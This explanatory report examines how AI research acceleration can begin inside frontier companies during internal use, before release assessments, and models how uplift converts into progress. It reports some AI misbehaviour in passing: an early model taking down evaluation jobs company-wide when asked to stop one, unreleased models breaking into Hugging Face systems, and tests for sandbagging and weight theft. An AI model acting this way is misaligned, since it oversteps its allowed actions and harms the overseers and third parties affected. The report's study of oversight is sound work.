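# Why faster AI research may show up inside AI companies before any release assessment

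## AI research ability, internal use and release assessments

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including research on making them safe. The few companies that do it at the largest scale, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies because their models are at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. These companies now use their own models for part of the research. AI research acceleration is an increase in the rate at which AI systems improve, caused at least partly by AI doing research. The term doesn't cover a company that improves faster only because it bought more chips.

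### The research and the models' part in it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a new training technique or a guess about why a model misbehaves, and decide which ones to test. Second, they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. Third, they run the experiment. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch for faults and step in. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

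AI companies use models unevenly across these stages, and coding is furthest along. In analysis, models already draw charts and pick out patterns across many runs. Chan and colleagues found little data on how much models help with monitoring training runs. For choosing ideas, they cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) and in some cases beat human experts.

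Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the job more finely in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, the model completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Research automation, meaning AI doing research work that people did before, is therefore a matter of degree, and a company can have a good deal of it without its overall pace changing. The ratings are Epoch's own and, as the group admits, quite subjective. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow, which a list of human tasks would not cover.

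Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff have used AI to write code. From 2023 to 2025 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them in. In 2025 and 2026 they moved to coding agents, models that take a series of actions on their own, which could write and edit entire files. By mid-2026 the agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, the company's model, wrote much of that code, while the engineers directed and reviewed the work.

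All of this is internal use, meaning a company's use of a model it built, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, defines the term more narrowly, covering only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. It forecast that the most advanced systems would remain unavailable to outsiders for long periods, possibly for as long as they were in use. A possible example emerged in August 2026, when Axios (2026) reported, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that Anthropic had an internal model apparently stronger than its best released one and did not plan to release it.

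### From training to release

In its safety policy, a frontier AI company sets out the catastrophic risks it will look for in its models and the protections it thinks each level of risk requires. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Such policies began as voluntary commitments, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

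Such policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or effect at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automated research, and Anthropic has reworded it more than once.

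In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model called Heron at the end of January. Internal use begins in the first week of February, when the company gives Heron to its own researchers, who have it write experiments for a successor called Osprey. The company's policy sets a capability threshold for models that could do a junior researcher's job for a week without help. In April, a testing team carries out the release assessment, which the company completes before making Heron available outside. The team gives Heron a set of research tasks, asks staff what the model has done for them, and writes up a judgement. Heron finishes most of the tasks but loses track of what it is doing in the longest ones. The team can't confirm that Heron has reached the threshold, but can no longer rule it out. The company formally states this on 1 May, which is called a threshold designation, and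 tightens security around the model. Heron goes on sale on 15 May, after the researchers have worked with it for more than three months.

Real release assessments draw on much the same mix of evidence. Anthropic publishes its assessments as "system cards", and the one for Claude Mythos Preview includes task-based tests of autonomy, an internal staff survey, and examples of where the model fell short of the company's own research scientists and engineers. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months on their own schedule and cover some models that the company uses only internally. A designation can therefore be made outside a release assessment, though the older rules tied the two closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic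 harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so it had to determine whether a model had such capabilities before releasing it.

Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. A model can therefore be designated because staff failed to rule the threshold out, as happened with Heron. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

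A designation is also only a company's statement, which others can dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

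### Ability, share, uplift and acceleration

Discussions of AI research often conflate four quantities that can change independently. Research ability is what research a model can do when tested. The share of research work is how much of a company's actual research the model does. Productivity uplift is how much more, or how much faster, a person works with AI than without it. Acceleration is a change in how fast the models themselves improve.

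Heron might pass every test on diagnosing failed training runs and still do none of that work, because the company doesn't give it access to the training machines. Similarly, Chan and colleagues doubt that benchmark gains translate directly into productivity, because fitting a tool into real work causes friction that tests leave out. The tests are also narrower than the job. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small, old language model, which benchmarks cover, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

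The share of work done by AI also does not translate directly into uplift. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming, among other things, that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Asking people how much AI helps them does not easily solve the problem. In reporting on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) cited its early-2025 study, in which participants overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

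Most confusion arises in the step from uplift to acceleration. A researcher's productivity is an input to progress. If everyone at Heron's company tests ideas twice as fast but the number of chips for experiments stays the same, some of those ideas have to wait for chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that people could read its threshold for "doubling the rate of progress" as a doubling of researchers' productivity, and it changed the text to clarify that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.

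Doubling the rate of progress is demanding under the policy's arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal.

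A company could also underestimate acceleration by assuming there is none to worry about while its models cannot yet replace its researchers. Research could speed up substantially before then if many people each get a good deal of help from AI. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on roughly this ground, saying its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

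*Four views of AI automation*, an essay from the period of the 2025 models, similarly distinguishes between the model, researcher, lab and economy, with a different measure for each. It treats the lab as the most important level because a lab can use gains in its own productivity directly to make further gains. The essay could cite no public studies at that level.

### Two meanings of speed-up

A claim that AI research is "twice as fast" needs a baseline. Speed-up over history is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in some chosen earlier period, whatever caused the change. Speed-up over no AI is the current rate divided by the rate the same company would have today without AI assistance.

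Suppose Heron's company measures progress on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models from different dates can be compared. Its models used to gain 10 points a year. The table shows two situations the company might be in this May.

| Situation | Past rate | Rate now | Rate now without AI | Speed-up over history | Speed-up over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
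| The company has far more chips and staff | 10 | 20 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Good ideas have become harder to find | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With more chips and staff, progress has doubled and AI deserves only a modest part of the credit. Where ideas have become scarcer, a chart of progress looks perfectly flat although AI is doubling the company's pace. A simple identity connects the two measures:

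speed-up over history = speed-up over no AI × (rate now without AI ÷ past rate)

The speed-up over history and the speed-up over no AI are equal only when the company would be moving at its old pace without AI. The speed-up over history also depends on the period chosen as the baseline. If the well-supplied company used an earlier year with a rate of 8 points as its baseline, its speed-up over history would rise to 2.5, while its speed-up over no AI would stay at 1.25.

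In July 2026 Anthropic considered the case of the flat chart and decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet its threshold, even if that progress were dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

Both measures appear in public statements about Anthropic, often without a label. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed the company's view in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its central estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The August statement compares research speed with and without AI, while the November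 estimate compares it with an earlier period, so together they do not show that Anthropic crossed a twofold threshold in three months.

Speed-up over no AI is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody observes the same company without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. That share leaves out the effect of extra computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy when its researchers get more done.

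### A claim about timing and place

Frontier companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. AI research acceleration can therefore begin, and perhaps become substantial, inside a company before the release assessment on which a threshold designation has usually been based. This claim does not address how large the effect is or whether any threshold has been crossed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, made a broader version of the point. The claim would be wrong if companies assessed a model's research ability before their researchers could use it, or if the interval before assessment were too short for the model's work to contribute to a successor. It would be much weaker if heavy internal use did not change the pace of progress, or if any acceleration were visible as early and as clearly in released models as in unreleased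 ones.

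## How acceleration can build up before a release assessment

The case that acceleration can begin before a release assessment rests on five claims:

1. A company needs no outside users to speed up its own research, so the effect starts with internal use.
2. Internal use begins weeks or months before release.
3. Internal systems keep changing, and no single event prompts a company to reassess them.
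4. A release assessment tests one model on fixed tasks, many of them now too easy, while the company runs many copies of the model with large budgets.
5. Small gains from successive models add up, even if no single model stands out.

Some of these claims have better support than others. Anthropic has published dates that show six weeks of internal use before one major announcement. The claim about small gains still rests mostly on arithmetic. Companies have started to check some models earlier than they did when researchers first made the argument.

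### Origins in early 2025

The argument goes back to METR's January 2025 post. Safety policies at the time focused on testing models before public release. METR compared this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act on goals that nobody intended, such as by sabotaging research. Testing shortly before release does little to prevent these harms, so METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

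Faster AI research was a side issue in METR's post, but Apollo Research made it central in April 2025. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff an AI company has, so a company with a strong new model has good reason to use it for their work first. If that works, the next model arrives sooner and the company's lead grows. Apollo Research thought this could also make companies less keen to sell their best models, because a company that is ahead may gain more from using a model itself than from selling it.

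This argument was largely a forecast. Apollo Research acknowledged that people outside the companies knew little about internal use, and it relied on evidence such as Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. By 2026, the argument could be checked against named models and dates.

### The company as first user

The risk that a customer will use a model to make a biological weapon grows when the model goes on sale, so it makes sense to assess that risk shortly beforehand. Research acceleration doesn't depend on a sale, because the company itself is the user and already has the chips, the code and the people who know what to try next.

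Internal use can also give a model access that no customer would get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems that may be able to read a company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Staff sometimes use versions that comply with any request because they lack the training that makes a public model refuse. In their view, what a company does with its models internally today affects which models the public gets later, and when.

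Outsiders can also use AI models to speed up AI research, but only after the models are released. Their access limits how much of a head start internal use can give. If the best public model is nearly as good as the best internal one, most of the help is available to everyone.

The best-documented gap between internal use and public announcement is for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic decided against general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, cite the case as an example of frontier companies' general practice of using their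 most advanced models for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's own assessors probably had a somewhat shorter wait than the public, since they must have reached most of their conclusions before the system card came out.

Anthropic said its staff used Mythos Preview heavily in the meantime for coding and for generating data, which a company can use to train its next model. Staff also gave Mythos Preview more access than they gave earlier models and checked in on it less often.

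It is harder to establish whether six weeks of this did much for the next model. In the first weeks, several people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than it first looked or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported. Still, the episode is evidence that the model did useful work before the announcement, but not that it made a breakthrough.

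AI companies seem to differ in when outside safety tests take place. A survey that Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November asked five companies whether these tests came before or after broad internal use. One company answered before, and another answered after.

Some models may never get a release assessment. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, covering the period to 15 July, that disclosed two unreleased models called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff were using it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model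 2 was one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. It scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) equated this with about a month of progress, but suspected that the index understated a model built for internal work rather than general use. Results on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, fit that suspicion. Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. The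 test slightly disadvantages Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the problems that model could solve reliably. But the gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 is large for two models a month apart on the general index, which suggests that an internal model can be further ahead at research than at most other things.

### Changing systems, fixed tests

Mythos Preview changed between February and April. Staff used several earlier versions, and Anthropic adjusted the training more than once after seeing how those versions behaved. The results Anthropic published in April came from the final version unless otherwise stated, so some of the researchers' work in the preceding weeks relied on versions that most of the published tests didn't cover.

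Kwon and Casper expect that AI companies will normally change their internal systems without distinct steps between versions. Customers want stable versions, which pushes a company to change its products in distinct, visible steps, but nothing forces it to do so for the systems its staff use. It can retrain a system on its own data one week and connect it to another system the next, so an assessment from a month ago may no longer describe what staff are using.

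A model can become much better at a task without retraining if its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, changes. One of Anthropic's research tests asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with its standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty hours, so changing the scaffold took Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the forty-hour mark.

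Internal use offers a natural moment for an assessment, because someone has to decide when staff can start using a new model, and that decision can wait for a test. Later changes are harder to catch, because no one has to announce that a team has built a better scaffold or now runs a hundred agents instead of ten.

Even a well-timed assessment has to measure the right thing, and this has become harder. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to accelerate research. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can accelerate research, so the tasks were useful only while models failed them.

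Mythos Preview reached the marks equivalent to four and eight hours of human work on every task, and the forty-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. On a task to make language-model training faster, a fourfold speed-up would have matched four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview averaged nearly 52-fold. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that a model fell short of the threshold, a condition called saturation. By August, the company was less confident in its judgement of Model 2 than it had been in earlier risk reports. It said this was because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, Axios reported.

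Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model rediscovered four of the solution's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those ideas, test them and implement them. They treated the result as a lower bound because the model had little time and could run only a few experiments. A company can let many agents work on such a problem for weeks. The testers also warned that the problem was unusually suitable for automation, with a clear goal and quick feedback, and a good score on it may be weak evidence of how well the model would do vaguer work.

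Companies don't rely on release tests alone, so claims about the tests' weakness can go too far. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the AI research threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Similarly, METR noted that most of the company's autonomy tests were already saturated in February and that its judgement of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This kind of evidence can only come from internal use, so a company that completed its whole assessment before letting researchers use the model would not have it.

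A model's effect on the pace of progress shows up in the models that come after it, so no amount of internal use before release can reveal it. Anthropic pointed out that the pace of improvement up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help its predecessors gave, and that Mythos Preview's own contribution to later models was still unobserved in April. The release assessment therefore comes after a model has begun to affect research but before anyone can measure how much.

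### Small gains and a six-week lag

Suppose each new model lets a company make progress 5% faster than the one before it did. Nobody assessing any one of them would see much to worry about. But the gains multiply, so ten such models would raise the pace by 63% and fifteen would slightly more than double it.

Assessments sometimes compare an individual model with the existing trend. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic found the model's ability to accelerate internal research to be "in line with current trends". That is reassuring about Fable 5.1, but a company can still cross a threshold if the trend continues.

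How much of a problem this is depends on what the company compares each model with. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the pace from before AI had any accelerating effect. That baseline stays fixed as new models arrive, so applying the threshold properly means counting the accumulated gains. Anthropic's policy also requires it to discuss how a newly released model affects its risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report, so several small steps between reports should still count together. Measurement is the weak point, because staff who can't tell whether the total speed-up since 2023 is 1.6-fold or twofold may fall back on asking whether the newest model feels very different from the last one.

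Gains can also come in large jumps. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend, although the company attributed the jump to human research rather than help from AI.

The size of the lag also matters, and it is easy to work out. Take a company whose models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, somewhat below the pace implied by thezvi's estimate that 1.5 points is about a month of progress. If the company announces each model six weeks after internal use begins, the public is behind by

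14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points.

At twice the pace, the gap is about 3.2 points. The smaller figure is close to Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, which Anthropic could measure only with wide error bars. So a six-week lag hides fairly little progress, at least on a general index, and it doesn't hide a change of pace for long. If the pace of progress inside the company doubles and the lag stays the same, released models start to improve at the doubled rate six weeks later, although it will take a few more releases to be sure.

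A lengthening lag is more misleading. Suppose progress has already doubled to 28 points a year, and over the following year the company's delay before releasing a model grows from six weeks to six months. Its internal models gain 28 points in that year. Its released models gain only about 17, because the newest one is six weeks old at the start of the year and six months old at the end. Someone who could see only the released models would conclude that progress was about a quarter faster than the old 14 points a year, when it was twice as fast.

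### Competition and the length of the lag

Companies have strong reasons not to let the lag grow. They can't sell a model they haven't released, and customers may move to a rival that has released its newest one. In the example above, a company that released every model after two weeks would keep only about half a point hidden. This would help outsiders keep up, though they could mistake the shift to a shorter lag for faster research. If a company cut its lag from six months to six weeks over a year, its released models would gain about 19 points while the internal pace stayed at 14. The company might also save the time by testing less.

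Apollo Research expected competition to have the opposite effect and make leading companies hold back their best models. Model 2 isn't a clear example of this, although it looks like one, because an exploratory version never meant for customers is different from a finished product that the company keeps for itself. thezvi suggested several plausible reasons for not releasing it, including that it was too specialised, too dangerous, or would help competitors move faster. Only the last is the motive Apollo Research had in mind.

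### Checks before and during internal use

The strongest objection to this argument is that companies can test their models earlier, and to some extent they now do. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and they couldn't use it in tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could act on the company's systems. Teams from across the company ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed the results before giving everyone else access.

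The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring internal use afterwards. In one case, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it took down evaluation jobs across the company. Anthropic attributed the miss to the review's short window and a lack of very long agent sessions in the tests, and said it would repeat the review for future models.

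The review's tests, as Anthropic describes them, were designed to detect misbehaviour and the abilities a model would need to hide it, not to measure how much the model would speed up research. A company could run this kind of check on every model and still learn nothing about acceleration until later.

Before using Model 2 widely, Anthropic held another review and first tried the model in places with better controls. According to thezvi, this review was much shorter than a release assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and had to rely largely on evidence from older versions. He suggested that the main review should perhaps happen at this point, since the greatest danger may come from internal use. But a thorough review then would delay the company's research with every new model, and staff would not yet have the experience that now informs most of Anthropic's judgement.

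Regular risk reports can also cover models without waiting for their release. Without one, the public might not have heard of Model 2 at all. But the reports still leave gaps. The February 2026 report didn't discuss any model more capable than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February. Reports can be up to six months apart, and the August report appeared a month after the date it covered. On that schedule, a model that entered internal use on 16 July could go unmentioned until about February 2027, unless Anthropic released or disclosed it sooner. Maheshwari and colleagues would close this gap by having companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Occasional outside access also helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators studied the risk that agents in use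 inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act without their developers' knowledge.

OpenAI went furthest in the summer of 2026, when it restricted a model's internal use well before release. During testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. In response to the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research machines for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then gradually allowed this work to resume under tighter controls.

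On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. This meant roughly that Astra might be able to break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

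These measures slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of the work with Astra were still on hold, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), again before release.

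This is good evidence that a company can act quickly on an unreleased model, based on preliminary results and at a real disadvantage to itself. It is weaker evidence that a company would do the same for research acceleration. OpenAI was already running Astra internally when the results came in, so the check still came after internal use had begun. Cyber capability is also easier to detect, because a team can test a model against a well-defended system and find out within days whether it gets in. A company has to track its own progress for months to learn that a model has doubled the pace of AI research, and the model will be doing research throughout that time.

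## From faster tasks to faster progress

A model can make researchers much faster at some tasks without making the company's models improve much faster. The speedup usually shrinks when averaged over all of a researcher's work, and shrinks again when researchers' faster work is translated into progress. People who agree on how much faster the tasks have become can still disagree widely about how much this speeds up progress.

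### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer design, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up S is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the researchers at Heron's company spend half their time coding, and Heron makes coding eight times faster. In a ten-day project, the five days of coding now take about 0.6 days, while the other work still takes five. The project takes a little over 5.6 days, so the researchers are about 1.78 times as fast. If coding took no time, they would still be only twice as fast.

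Speeding up coding further gains them very little. If coding were a hundred times as fast, the researchers would be 1.98 times as fast overall. If Heron instead sped up four-fifths of their work eightfold, they would be 3.3 times as fast. So p matters more than s, and it is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's task ratings are a start, but a company would also need to know how much time each task takes.

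Checking the model's work also takes time. If the researchers spend a quarter of the time they used to spend coding on reviewing what Heron wrote, their overall speed-up falls from 1.78 to about 1.45.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, long sceptical of forecasts of explosive AI progress, apply the law to AI research in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even making the suitable parts a hundred times faster would barely change the overall pace. They add that some bottlenecks may be unknown because no one has run into them yet. For instance, few people saw the need for new energy infrastructure until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

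### Adding computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A common way to model this, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, is to multiply the two inputs after raising each to a power:

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If labour speeds up 1.78 times and the company has the same number of chips, progress speeds up by the square root of 1.78, or about 1.33 times. Doubling the speed of progress would take a fourfold labour speed-up. Faster coding could not achieve that at Heron's company, because it can at most double labour, which would speed up progress by 41%.

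The result also depends on how easily a company can replace compute with labour. Researchers with time to spare can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, running smaller ones, or getting more out of old results, but this helps less if an idea's value only shows up in a large training run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above and lower when substitution is harder. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

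| Labour speed-up | Hard to substitute (0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (1) | Easy to substitute (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

The choice of column hardly matters when the labour speed-up is modest, but it matters more than anything else when the speed-up is large. Where substitution is hard, progress never quite doubles, however large the speed-up. Extrapolating from early data is therefore risky, because a company with a labour speed-up of 1.78 would have great trouble telling from its own progress which column it was in.

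The company can also increase its effective compute without buying more chips. Improvements to the efficiency of existing systems are easy to score, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents have already been useful for this work. If Heron also rewrote the company's software so that the same chips ran 20% more experiments, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.46 instead of 1.33.

### Doing more of what has become cheap

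Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. When coding becomes cheap, they tend to do more of it.

Suppose Heron's users still spend half their time coding, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. If their research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, with equal weights, it rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8. This is well above 1.78 because they use faster coding to do things that weren't worth the effort before.

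Uplift can also be measured by how long last week's work would have taken without Heron. That is four and a half weeks, because the coding half would have taken eight times as long. But nobody would have written all that code by hand, and much of it is worth less than the hours it would have taken to write. The same company could therefore correctly report an uplift of 1.78, 2.83 or 4.5.

A case from Anthropic shows how large the last kind of figure can get. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cited it as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it would be wrong to count it as four years of research saved.

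### Eight times as much code

In July 2026 Kwa tried to use Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate the uplift of its researchers. Anthropic counted lines of code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026. It described the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, while Kwa used 2021 to 2024. The choice makes little difference because, by Anthropic's account, the figure was flat until the end of 2024. The figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the past year, including engineers as well as researchers, and it can't show how the median contributor's output changed.

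An eightfold rise in code output differs from an eightfold rise in coding speed. If coding initially takes half of staff time, then under Amdahl's law, coding eight times faster yields only 1.78 times as much code, because staff then spend most of their time on other work. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the output. Anthropic's eightfold rise in output is therefore inconsistent with the simplest version of the law, in which each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, unless much of the new code is padding.

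Kwa started with the Cobb-Douglas case. If researchers spent about half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, the uplift is 2.83. He then varied how well code substitutes for other research work, and the uplift barely changed. If it substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), staff will have shifted their time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce that much code, and the uplift is about 2.75. If it substitutes well (an elasticity of 2), they will have shifted towards coding, so a speed-up of just under five is enough, and the uplift is about 2.91. The uplift would be much less certain if it were estimated from coding speed alone.

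This uplift estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to that degree, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. He put the real increase nearer 2.5-fold, which would reduce the uplift to 1.6.

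Kwa argued that wordier code can't easily explain most of the count's rise from 2.5 to 8 times its old level, because that rise took place within half a year, when AI was already writing most of the code. He had less evidence about the code's value. His model assumes that staff split their time in the way that is best for research, but people also write code because it has become fun or because their company encourages AI use. AI may also help most with routine code that matters least, which would lower the uplift further. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

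Even a 2.83-fold labour speed-up would not mean that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Under this formula, with compute held fixed, a 2.83-fold labour speed-up makes research about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5-fold. Greenblatt had published the formula during an argument with Anthropic over how to convert labour speed-ups into research progress.

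### What a fourfold uplift would do

In April, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average, compared with having no AI. The company took the figure seriously but estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because promising ideas still have to be tested at scale. It said uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, which would be about fortyfold, to double the pace of progress this way. It didn't publish the calculation.

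Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took "fourfold" to mean that the company would do just as well without AI if its staff did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. He calls this serial labour acceleration. It is worth more than having four times as many staff, and much more than having AI do three-quarters of the work.

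His estimate has two steps. He raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so with fixed compute a fourfold labour speed-up makes AI research about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to research, and the rest to ever larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

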